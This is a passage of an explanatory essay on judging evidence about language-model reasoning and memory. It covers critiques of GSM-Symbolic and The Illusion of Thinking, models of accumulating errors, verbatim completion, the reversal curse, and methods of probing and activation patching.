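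The falls in the weaker models are also open to dispute. If each answer is like an independent toss of a weighted coin, a score of 85 per cent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Phi-3-mini's fall of 4.3 points is well within that margin. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original scores as exact, but after criticism from Ivanova and colleagues, they accepted that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

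They defend their assumptions by describing a "true reasoner", which would answer a question and every version of it with different names either all correctly or all incorrectly. Gemma2-9B doesn't behave like this, so it doesn't perfectly execute a procedure that ignores names. But a model that used the right method and made a mistake on one question in twenty would also fail this standard.

The team also suggests that some original questions had leaked into the models' training data. Such leaks would make the original scores too high, but they wouldn't show that the models can't solve new questions. Gemma2-9B still solved 79 per cent of the versions with new names and numbers.

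The extra clauses affected the weaker models more. Mirzadeh and colleagues examined the calculations in Gemma2-9B's answers to check whether arithmetic mistakes were responsible. The model got 98.9 per cent of them right on GSM8K and 97.1 per cent on the questions with two extra clauses. The team concludes that arithmetic is unlikely to explain the fall.

However, small error rates add up over several calculations. If an original question needs four calculations and a longer one needs six, the model would get every calculation right on 96 per cent of the original questions and 84 per cent of the longer ones. Arithmetic errors could therefore account for about 12 points of Gemma2-9B's 45-point fall, so the team's conclusion holds for most of the fall.

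### Irrelevant details and human readers

The irrelevant statements lowered accuracy the most. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

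Another possible explanation is that the models treated the detail as relevant because school problems rarely include irrelevant facts. A reader might suppose that the writer wanted the small kiwis left out. Another question, about how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" part of the purchase, is ambiguous even to a careful reader. Both explanations predict that the model will subtract, so the wrong answers don't favour either one.

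In one follow-up test, the team showed models eight solved examples in which the right answer ignored a statement of this kind. If the models had only misread the writer's intentions, these examples should have helped, but Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This is evidence against the misreading explanation, though only for two small models.

The team gave none of these questions to people. They write that one wouldn't expect the scores of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics to vary so much when only the names change, and that people's errors on such questions should be very rare. Wu and colleagues likewise only hypothesise that people could adapt to their altered tasks given enough time. If children also subtract the small kiwis, the mistake is poor evidence that a model lacks something children have. A fair comparison would give people the same wording and a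 chance to check their work.

### Puzzles that grow longer

Researchers can also keep the rules of a puzzle fixed and make it larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

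Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied by model and type of puzzle. Near that point, the reasoning traces became shorter although the models had room to write more. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities", and they describe the shorter traces as a sign of a fundamental limit. They acknowledge that they couldn't examine the internal states of the closed models.

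The most serious objection came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat holding k people can carry N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so a three-person boat can carry at most five pairs across.

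Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from a revised version of their paper. They point out that most of the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. The mistake therefore invalidates part of the data but not the failures on the smaller puzzles.

Lawsen also argues that the models ran into output length limits. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a solution for 12 disks but not 13. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, and therefore suggests that they chose to stop early, quoting one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. A model that was only shortening a correct list wouldn't make a wrong move so early.

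Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. Lawsen takes this to demonstrate "intact reasoning capabilities". But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could have reproduced the program from its training data. Changing one of the puzzle's rules and asking for a new program would be a better test. These outputs also don't establish the favourable mechanism claim that models understand the solution but choose not to write it out.

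### Collapse from small errors

Shojaee and colleagues describe the sudden fall in accuracy as a collapse of reasoning, but a model that applied the right method with occasional slips would also fail suddenly. Suppose that it makes each move correctly with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing the Tower of Hanoi without an error is

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 0.99 | Success if p = 0.999 |
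|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model gets 1 per cent of moves wrong in the Tower of Hanoi, its success rate falls from 73 per cent with five disks to almost zero with nine, even though it uses the same method throughout. The fall looks sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

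Shojaee and colleagues considered a version of this explanation. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the random choice of tokens, and it still failed at eight disks. But a model can compute the wrong next move without random sampling. The prompt for a given number of disks is also always the same, so repeated runs at temperature zero should give essentially the same answer and provide little evidence of how often the model would make a mistake.

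Another of their findings does count against the simplest form of the explanation. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come, on average, at about the same move in any long puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It also made only about four correct moves in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have had less practice with them in training.

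Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed a more realistic account. They propose that small errors in attention build up over a long task until one pushes the model to a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two such directions, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

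where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at a length of 50, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. The simpler assumption that each output token has an independent chance of being wrong did not fit well. Their work shows that accuracy can fall sharply without a change in how the model works.

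The claim that errors in attention cause the fall is another mechanism claim that rests on outputs. The formula's fit doesn't establish it, because other processes could produce the same curve. The formula fitted about equally well with correlated or independent errors along the text, and the researchers chose the correlated version because its numbers were easier to interpret.

### Tests of newer models

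In a later test of the same kind, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine puzzles to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent beyond a certain level of difficulty. They reason that accuracy should fall gradually if a model uses a real algorithm and abruptly if it uses rough shortcuts. But they also note that a constant error rate, for which they give the formula, leads to a sharp collapse. An abrupt fall could therefore come from either kind of model.

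Newer models do much better on some kinds of trick question. *BrainBench* (2026) sorts trick questions by the kind of mistake they tend to cause. On questions full of misleading details, GPT-4o Mini scored 40 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93 per cent. On questions that encourage a false default assumption, GPT-4o Mini scored 7 per cent and Claude Opus with extended thinking scored 87 per cent.

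The improvement wasn't uniform. The best score on questions with an unstated physical constraint was 73 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. On negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with thinking scored 47 per cent, while the older GPT-4o Mini scored 73 per cent. *BrainBench* uses different questions from *GSM-Symbolic*, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the *BrainBench* scores are a reason not to assume that language models in general share the failures of 2024 models. Higher scores also don't show that the newer models have switched from matching patterns to reasoning, since these models could have learned more patterns or made fewer slips.

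### Predicting the errors

Wrong answers are more informative when researchers have worked out beforehand which errors each explanation predicts. In base 9, for example, 25 + 36 has several likely wrong answers:

| What the model might do | Answer |
|---|---|
| Add correctly in base 9 | 62 |
| Ignore the instruction and use base 10 | 61 |
| Add in base 9 but forget to carry | 52 |
| Convert to base 10, add, and forget to convert back | 56 |

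A single answer is weak evidence, but a model that often gave the base-10 answer would be making a different mistake from one that often forgot to carry. The two models would have the same accuracy if they failed equally often.

*LEAD* (2026) uses a similar idea for the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with checkers. The prompt gives the best strategy, and the model has to write both its next move and the resulting arrangement, so researchers can tell a wrong move from a correct move whose result was recorded wrongly. In another condition, the model receives only the current arrangement and makes a single move. If it does this well but fails over a long series of moves, it can apply the rule, and the failures come from losing track or from accumulated errors.

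A prediction can also rule out a favoured explanation. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* examined why Gemma 4 tends to prefer the first of two conflicting documents. One hypothesis was that the model copies from a repeated phrase such as "is Agile", so removing the phrase should weaken the preference. Removing it strengthened the preference when the headings were neutral and made no clear difference when they suggested authority. The first result is the opposite of the prediction, although the test used only 13 pairs of words.

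### Completing a passage word for word

Claims about memorisation often rest on a different test, in which a model receives the start of a passage. If the model continues it word for word, researchers often conclude that the passage was in its training data. Liu and colleagues removed passages from the training data and found that models could sometimes still complete them (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025).

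*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats one of these experiments with OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The researchers gave the model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. They then took 1,000 of the sequences it completed and removed every exact copy from the data used to train a new version of the model. Many of the texts the original model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. A copyright notice with a different year would therefore remain in the data and could teach the new model nearly the same words.

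Whether a model trained on a passage depends on what counts as the same passage. Under a common definition, a passage is in the training data if the data contain a run of n consecutive tokens from it. With n = 50, a licence with one changed word in the middle may not count. A smaller n includes more near-copies but soon becomes too broad. With n = 5, a new novel could count as being in the training data because it contains the phrase "at the end of the".

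Some completions survived even when Liu and colleagues filtered the data with n = 5. They included a list of dates in December, a list of American presidents and their terms of office, and a dictionary page about the mushroom *Gyromitra infula*. A model could produce the dates by counting, and the dictionary page by putting the mushroom's name into a template it had learned from other pages. It could have learned the list of presidents as a piece of text or assembled it from separate facts. "Memorised" is accurate if it means only that the model can produce the text exactly, but it is a claim about mechanism if it means that the weights hold that text as a sequence.

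Exact completion can still be strong evidence that a passage was in the training data, if a model would rarely produce the passage otherwise. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the test = odds before × P(completes | trained on it) / P(completes | not trained on it)

Suppose a model completes 60 per cent of the passages it trained on. If it also completes 20 per cent of similar passages it never saw, as might happen with boilerplate, completing a passage multiplies the odds that the model trained on it by only 3. If it completes just 0.1 per cent of unseen passages, as might happen with unusual prose, success multiplies those odds by 600. Researchers can estimate the rate for unseen passages by testing similar texts that people wrote after the model's training ended. Failure to complete a passage is much weaker evidence. Even with unusual prose, it divides the odds by only about 2.5,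 because the model also fails to complete 40 per cent of the passages it trained on.

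## Training on known facts: the reversal curse

When a language model gives a wrong answer, outsiders usually can't check whether its training text contained the fact. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts and training a model on them. Because the facts appear nowhere else, the researchers know how often the training text included each one, in what words and in which order. If they change one of these features and the answers change, they have good evidence of that feature's effect.

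Much of this research is about the order in which a text states a fact. A model that learns from a text who directed a film can often name the film when asked about the director, but not the director when asked about the film. Researchers call this the reversal curse. They agree that it happens but disagree about whether the model lacks the reverse fact or fails to recall it.

### Facts in one order

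In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on invented facts. One set of 30 facts put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another set of 30 put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The team then asked the models about every fact in both directions. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the largest GPT-3 model.

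| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The score of 50 per cent is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

A model could answer wrongly even if training had made the right name more likely, so the team gave the models the descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference in GPT-3 models of several sizes. The averages cover 30 facts and three training runs per size, so the test could have missed a very small difference, but learning the forward sentence did little or nothing to make the right name more likely given the description.

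Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help. The team also included a third set of facts in both orders, which might have taught the models that such sentences can be reversed, but this made no difference. GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt, so the problem concerns facts in the weights. The problem also isn't limited to fine-tuning. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure with biographies of 100,000 invented people.

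Berglund's team also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the child when given the parent 33 per cent of the time. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. The team calls its conclusions from this test tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. The web probably has many more sentences that lead from Cruise to his mother than the other way round, but this is a guess about the training data that the experiment with invented facts did not require.

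The invented facts firmly support the conclusion that, under ordinary training, learning "A is B" doesn't make a model more likely to produce A from B. They are much weaker evidence about how the model stores those facts. A printed phone book sorted by surname contains every number, but a reader who has only a number would have to search the whole book to find its owner. Similarly, a model's weights might link Barrington to her film in a way that only her name activates. They might also contain no real link between the two, only a tendency to write certain words after her name.

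Berglund and colleagues write in their title that models "fail to learn" the reverse and in a caption that GPT-4 "fails to retrieve" it, so their wording fits either possibility. They also accept that no direct test can show whether a model has deduced "B is A", because models learn to predict what people would write and might not reveal the deduction when asked.

### When the options include the answer

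In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities and tested them with multiple-choice questions as well as open ones. On facts learned name first, the models scored under 4 per cent when an open question asked for the name that matched a description. When the question listed four names, they chose the right one 65 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The team concludes that the curse is probably a failure of backward recall, and that the models do grasp that the name and the description belong to the same person.

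Calderon and colleagues found something similar with real facts from Wikipedia. On open questions, GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74 per cent of the facts it encoded, compared with 83 per cent for the direct ones. Reasoning traces cut that gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions with four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that "LLMs are aware of the bidirectional association of the fact" and that only recall fails.

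But the options supply A. A model that can only go from names to descriptions could take each name in turn, work out what it knows about that person, and choose the one that fits. By Bayes' rule, if the four names are equally likely beforehand,

P(name | description) = P(description | name) / sum of P(description | name) over the four options

Suppose the model gives the right description a probability of 0.5 after the right name and 0.001 after each of three wrong names. It should then choose the right name 0.5/0.503, or 99 per cent, of the time, even though it has learned the fact only from name to description, whereas an open question gives it no names to start from.

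The facts that Lin's team taught with the description first can be used to test this reading. The models scored 85 to 94 per cent on open questions about these facts in the trained direction, so they had learned something. If they had formed a two-way association, the options should have helped them here as well.

| Order in training | The question gives | Two-way association predicts | Lookup from names only predicts | Right answers, six models |
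|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | success | success | 65–75% |
| Name first | the description | success | success | 65–78% |
| Description first | the name | success | chance | 24–28% |
| Description first | the description | success | chance | 22–31% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the models could have produced the name from the description and then looked for it among the options, but evidently didn't. Lin and colleagues point out that simple co-occurrence can't explain the table, since names and descriptions appeared together in both sets.

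Their explanation is that models begin with names. When they told the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually had a name as its subject, even for facts learned the other way round. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. It wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed the piece, and chose Pendleton. The team also found that attention to names affected the answer more than attention to descriptions did in the middle and later layers. This explains the results well, but it weakens the claim that success on multiple choice shows that models understand equivalence, because a model that starts from each name needs only the forward fact.

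Calderon's comparison has further problems because the facts are real. The direction of a fact depends on which name comes first in one Wikipedia paragraph, and other pages may well state it the other way round. The formats also differ in more than direction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid reverse. For instance, many films premiere at one festival, so Calderon's team had to add the director's name to the question asking which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Another reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which a careful reader can rule out without knowing anything about music. Direction alone gives no reason to expect reverse questions to be easier, so something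 like this probably affected the scores.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers would train an open model on invented facts that put the name first, then test each fact twice with the same four names. In the first test, the question wouldn't list the names, and researchers would compare the probability the model gives each one as the answer. In the second, the question would list the names as options. If the weights hold a two-way association that is too weak for the model to produce the name unaided, the right name should be more probable than the others in both tests. If the model can only start from a name, it should score at chance in the first test and well in the second.

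The models performed at chance in Berglund's comparison of log-probabilities, which was close to the first of these tests. Lin's questions were the second test, and the models succeeded. Together the results favour one-way lookup, at least for small sets of invented facts, though the two teams used different models. The results would also fit an association that becomes active only when both the name and the description are in the prompt. This would be hard to distinguish from one-way lookup using outputs alone, except that the association should also have worked for the facts learned description first.

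### Two repairs and what they changed

Some ways of training a model remove the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what these methods change inside a model. They compared three training objectives, which are rules for what the model has to predict:

- In ordinary training, it predicts each token from the ones before it.
- In masked training, the method behind BERT, it predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides.
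- In the third method, an ordinary left-to-right model receives a copy of the sentence with some tokens hidden and then has to predict the full sentence.

They write a fact as "A > B", where A is the source, and its reverse as "B < A". Their simplest test used small models trained from scratch on 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The training data included almost all the facts in both directions, so the models could learn which relations were inverses. It included 200 test facts only as "A > B", and the models were then tested on completing "B <". Ordinary training gave scores near zero on this and the team's other tests, while the two repairs gave much higher scores. The table gives the percentage of reverse questions answered correctly.

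| Test | Masked training | Masked copy, then full sentence | Either method, source name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The gap between the two methods in the lower rows may have little to do with the methods, since the team used BERT-Large for one and the much newer Gemma-3 4B for the other. The last column is more informative. Reversal failed completely when the team never hid the source name, so that the models never had to work it out from the rest of the sentence. In the third method, the model still had to write A as part of the full sentence, but it could copy A from the text before it. Reversal therefore depends on practice at producing A from B when A is hidden.

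This is a causal claim about training, and outputs are enough to support it because the team changed what the models had to predict and measured the result. In a starker test of the same point, they trained masked models on "A > B" without ever hiding B, then asked them to complete "A >". The models scored zero, so including a name in every training example is evidently not enough for a model to be able to produce it.

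The repaired models produced the source only when it correctly completed the sentence. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", so they had learned more than that A and B go together.

None of this settles whether a repaired model stores one fact that it can use in both directions or a separate entry for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues investigated this by recording activations at the position where the model gives its answer, once for "A >" and once for "B <". Averaged over 20 facts, the two sets of activations were far apart. With masked training, the activations for a fact were no closer to those for its reverse than to those for unrelated facts.

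Activations that are far apart could still be connected by a consistent rule, so the team looked for one. They subtracted the activations for each reverse fact from those for its forward version, then did the same for pairs of different facts. They used a probe, a small classifier, to predict from each difference which kind of pair it came from. In the models trained on masked copies, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the models with masked training, it mostly failed to distinguish them from pairs of facts about the same source. The team concludes that the results are consistent with two distinct entries, one for each direction.

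They add that the test covers only linear structure and doesn't rule out "a potential systematic nonlinear reversal mapping", a more complicated rule for converting one direction into the other that subtraction can't reveal. The two prompts also have different answers, so the activations just before the answer would differ even if both prompts drew on a single record earlier in the network. The distances suggest that the models trained on masked copies group facts by source more strongly, but the probes suggest the opposite.

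A more direct test would be to change one entry and see whether the other survived, but the team didn't do this. Research on editing models comes closer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test, BAKE, in which an edit can change a fact in the forward direction but leave the reverse answer unchanged. Two separate entries would explain this well, though an edit could also alter only part of a shared entry.

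An appendix to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* gives a more cautious reading of the results. The models with masked training had never seen the test facts in reverse, yet they answered the reverse questions and rejected the wrong ones. Their behaviour could be called generalisation. The team calls the question of whether they did it with separate memories "an implementation debate".

### Training signal, binding and word order

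*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers an explanation of why ordinary training on a fact doesn't teach its reverse, based on a theorem about a simplified model. Training on forward facts builds up one block of the weight matrix, but the block needed for reverse answers stays at zero. The right name then scores the same as any wrong one, as Berglund's team found in GPT-3's outputs. This agreement makes the explanation plausible for larger models, but the proof doesn't extend to them.

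Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, look for the cause in how a model represents people and things. They propose that a transformer forms one representation of a person when it reads the name and a different one when it predicts the name, and fails to bind the two together. They also propose that similar names interfere with each other during training. If a and b are the representations of two people, and α and β are the activations that produce them, one training step changes a by

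Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

Here L is the error that training reduces and η is the step size. The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the error for a. The second moves a in the direction that reduces the error for b, and it grows with the overlap α·β. If two people share a surname, α and β will probably overlap, so learning about one person interferes with what the model has learned about the other.

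To test this, they first gave each person and relation its own entry in the model's vocabulary, so no names shared parts. A standard transformer could then learn reversal. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. With two-part names that overlapped, standard transformers scored 0.0 per cent. A design that makes predictions with whole representations instead of tokens restored much of the ability to reverse facts, but did worse as more people shared each name. A memory layer that keeps names apart improved performance further.

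Apart from the formula, this evidence consists of scores. Wang and Sun changed the internal design of their models, which is a stronger test than changing a prompt. They inferred from accuracy that ordinary transformers represent a person inconsistently, but a design can fix a failure without removing its original cause. They acknowledge that they built their designs for this one task and that the designs depend on knowing in advance where the model forms its representations.

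Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, attribute the reversal curse to word order. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts about invented families and separately tested inverting the relation and reversing the order, which earlier tests had done together. After "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" inverts the relation but keeps the order, because the model is still given A and must produce B. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the relation and reverses the order. With suitable training, the models got over 95 per cent right on inverse relations in the original order. They did far worse when the order was reversed, even for symmetric relations such as friendship.

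The difference almost vanished for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. It also vanished in a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from a bias in left-to-right decoding, in which a model writes one token after another. Their result with jobs counts against decoding as the cause, because those models also wrote from left to right and did almost equally well in both directions. The order of the training sentences is a better explanation.

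The claim about order is based only on outputs. The team also examined the models layer by layer, but only on prompts that stated the forward fact, so that analysis doesn't test recall from the weights. They also describe their diffusion training as immature. Diffusion models sometimes show the reversal curse too, according to analyses cited in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*.

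Word order and binding are hard to separate in these results. Each person in Zhu's families has a first, middle and last name, each drawn from a pool of only 100. Even in the smaller datasets, with 2,000 families, at least 40 people on average share each first name, so Wang and Sun's account predicts trouble with reversal here too. Repeating the experiment with a single, unshared token for each person would help separate the two explanations. The models should still fail if order alone is the cause, but many of the failures should disappear if binding is. Wang and Sun's first test was much like this, and their model succeeded even though it predicted from left to right and had seen each test fact in only one direction. This is fairly strong evidence that order isn't the whole explanation.

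## Evidence from inside the model: probes and interventions

Studying only models' answers did not settle several disputes about recall, including whether a model that gets a fact wrong has stored it. A researcher with access to the model's weights can look for the fact in the activations, change those activations, and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

### How to test a claim of recall

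Suppose an open-weight model reliably completes "Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in the year" with 2018. The claim to test is that the model recalls the year when it reads Pennington's name, and that its answer depends on this recall.

The researchers begin by writing down the token positions and layers at which they expect the year to appear. They might predict that it is present at the last token of the name by layer 15 of 30, and at the last token of the prompt by layer 22. The activations at the name don't depend on the words after it, so if the year is already there, the model must retrieve it regardless of what the rest of the prompt asks. The researchers should make these choices beforehand, because a search through 30 layers and a dozen positions will probably find a good result by chance.

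They then train a probe to read the year of induction from the activations at the names of several hundred inventors. The probe has to be small, because a powerful one might compute things that the rest of the model could not. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt. You can surely follow the clues if a child can, but you might not be able to if all you know is that a clever friend can. A child's failure wouldn't show that you would fail too, so a probe that fails is poor evidence that the information is absent.

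Even a small probe can memorise its training data. If researchers train it on some sentences about each inventor and test it on other sentences about the same people, it may learn which name goes with which year. To detect this, they can use a control task, in which they assign each inventor a random year and train an identical probe on those years. If the probes score 80 per cent on the real years and 75 per cent on the random ones, memorisation explains most of the first probe's success. If the scores are 80 and 10 per cent, most of the information must come from the activations.

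A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the year. The Hall of Fame inducted many of the best-known inventors early, so a probe that detected fame would probably predict the year better than chance, even for people who weren't in its training data. Yetman describes a real case in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of a LLaMA model. The probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance, so they had probably learned something that was correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

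A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, the researchers use activation patching. They run the same sentence about Thomas Edison, who entered the Hall of Fame in 1973, and save the activation at the last token of his name. They then run the sentence about Pennington again, replacing her activation with Edison's. They predict that the model will now answer 1973. If it gives some other wrong year, the patch may only have damaged the computation.

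To measure the effect, let d be the logit of 1973 minus the logit of 2018:

effect = (d_patched − d_Pennington) / (d_Edison − d_Pennington)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it moved the model all the way to its usual preference for Edison. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of 1973 | Logit of 2018 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
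| Edison | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Pennington with Edison's activation | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The effect is (3.4 + 3) / (5 + 3), or 0.8. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the patch raises the probability of 1973 from about 5 per cent to 97 per cent. A patch with an effect of 0.3 would raise it only to 35 per cent. The model would still usually answer 2018, so a researcher who counted only changed answers could miss the effect.

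Even with an effect of 0.8, the patch may have carried either the year of induction or Edison's identity, from which later layers looked up the year. To separate these explanations, the researchers can change only the part of Pennington's activation from which the probe reads the year of induction, and also ask the model when she was born. If that part carries Edison's identity, the answer should shift from 1872, her birth year, to 1847, his.

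| What the change affected | Answer for induction | Answer for birth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 2018 | 1872 |
| The person's identity | 1973 | 1847 |
| The year of induction alone | 1973 | 1872 |
| The model's general tendency to write "1973" | 1973 | 1973 |

The claim of recall at the name predicts 1973 for the induction and 1872 for the birth.

The researchers can then remove the component that they think supplies the year. Replacing its output with its average over many prompts usually works better than setting it to zero, since zero may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. If the researchers are right, the model should now get the years of induction wrong but still copy a year stated in the prompt. If it can't copy one either, they may only have damaged the model.

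Finally, they repeat the tests with inventors they haven't used before and with new phrasings, such as a casual question or a sentence in another language. A component that matters for only one sentence pattern might have more to do with the pattern than with the fact.

### Where models recall facts

The prediction that the year appears first at the name comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva and colleagues studied two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They proposed that recall has three stages. First, early layers add many facts about the subject to the activation at its last token. Next, information about which fact is needed reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers copy that fact from the subject to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

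Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between particular positions in particular layers and measuring how much the prediction worsened. This is much stronger evidence for a sequence of steps than any pattern of right answers. But the result is an average over short prompts for one attribute of a named subject. A newer model that writes a long trace before its answer may go through these steps many times, or reach the answer another way.

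In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the location of a fact in a model, as measured by causal tracing, had almost no bearing on which layer was best to edit to change that fact. In causal tracing, researchers garble the subject's name in the prompt, restore the original activations in one place at a time, and see where this brings back the right answer.

Tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover an answer, while editing shows where changing the weights can change one. An edit in a late layer could replace 2018 with 1973 after earlier layers have correctly recalled 2018. That would be enough for a developer who only wants a different answer, but not for one who has to delete the fact, because it would still be in the weights.

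Studies from 2026 have combined several steps of the test. In their experiment with Mozart's age, Brauer and colleagues read a recalled fact from DeepSeek V3's activations and predicted how moving activations would change the answer. The model usually didn't give the predicted answer, so the moved activations probably only partly determined its answer. Farahani and colleagues' interventions are direct evidence that recalling from the weights and copying from the prompt can occur separately. Both results concern how models use a fact when answering a question, and they provide less evidence about how the weights store it.

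### Knowledge in activations and in answers

Researchers can use probes to look for facts that a model has stored but gets wrong. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues compared the factual knowledge they could score from a model's activations with the knowledge it expressed in its outputs. If the activations score higher, the difference measures hidden knowledge.

Such a comparison must score outputs and activations on the same scale. One option is to take a right answer and several wrong ones, and calculate the share of wrong answers that the right one outscores. Suppose the candidates for the year of Pennington's induction are 2018 and four wrong years. If the model's token probabilities rank 2018 above two of the wrong years, its outputs score 50 per cent. If a probe that reads the activations for each candidate ranks 2018 above all four, the activations score 100 per cent.

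A gap like this is better evidence than Calderon and colleagues' two sets of scores that access is a separate problem, because both measurements use the same question and candidate answers. The token probabilities also take near misses into account.

But unlike the token probabilities, the probe was trained on examples labelled right and wrong, so it may have learned what right answers tend to look like. Researchers could check for this by running the comparison on facts that became true after the model's training ended. The model can't have stored those facts, so a probe that still ranks the right answers higher must be relying on plausibility.

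Even if the probe passes this check, the model may be unable to use the information the probe reads. The researchers could test this by strengthening the signal in the activations and checking whether the model answers more questions correctly. If it does, the knowledge was hidden but usable. If the answers don't change, "the model knows the year" would be true only in the weak sense that an outside classifier can find the year in the activations.

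### When a probe fits and a patch fails

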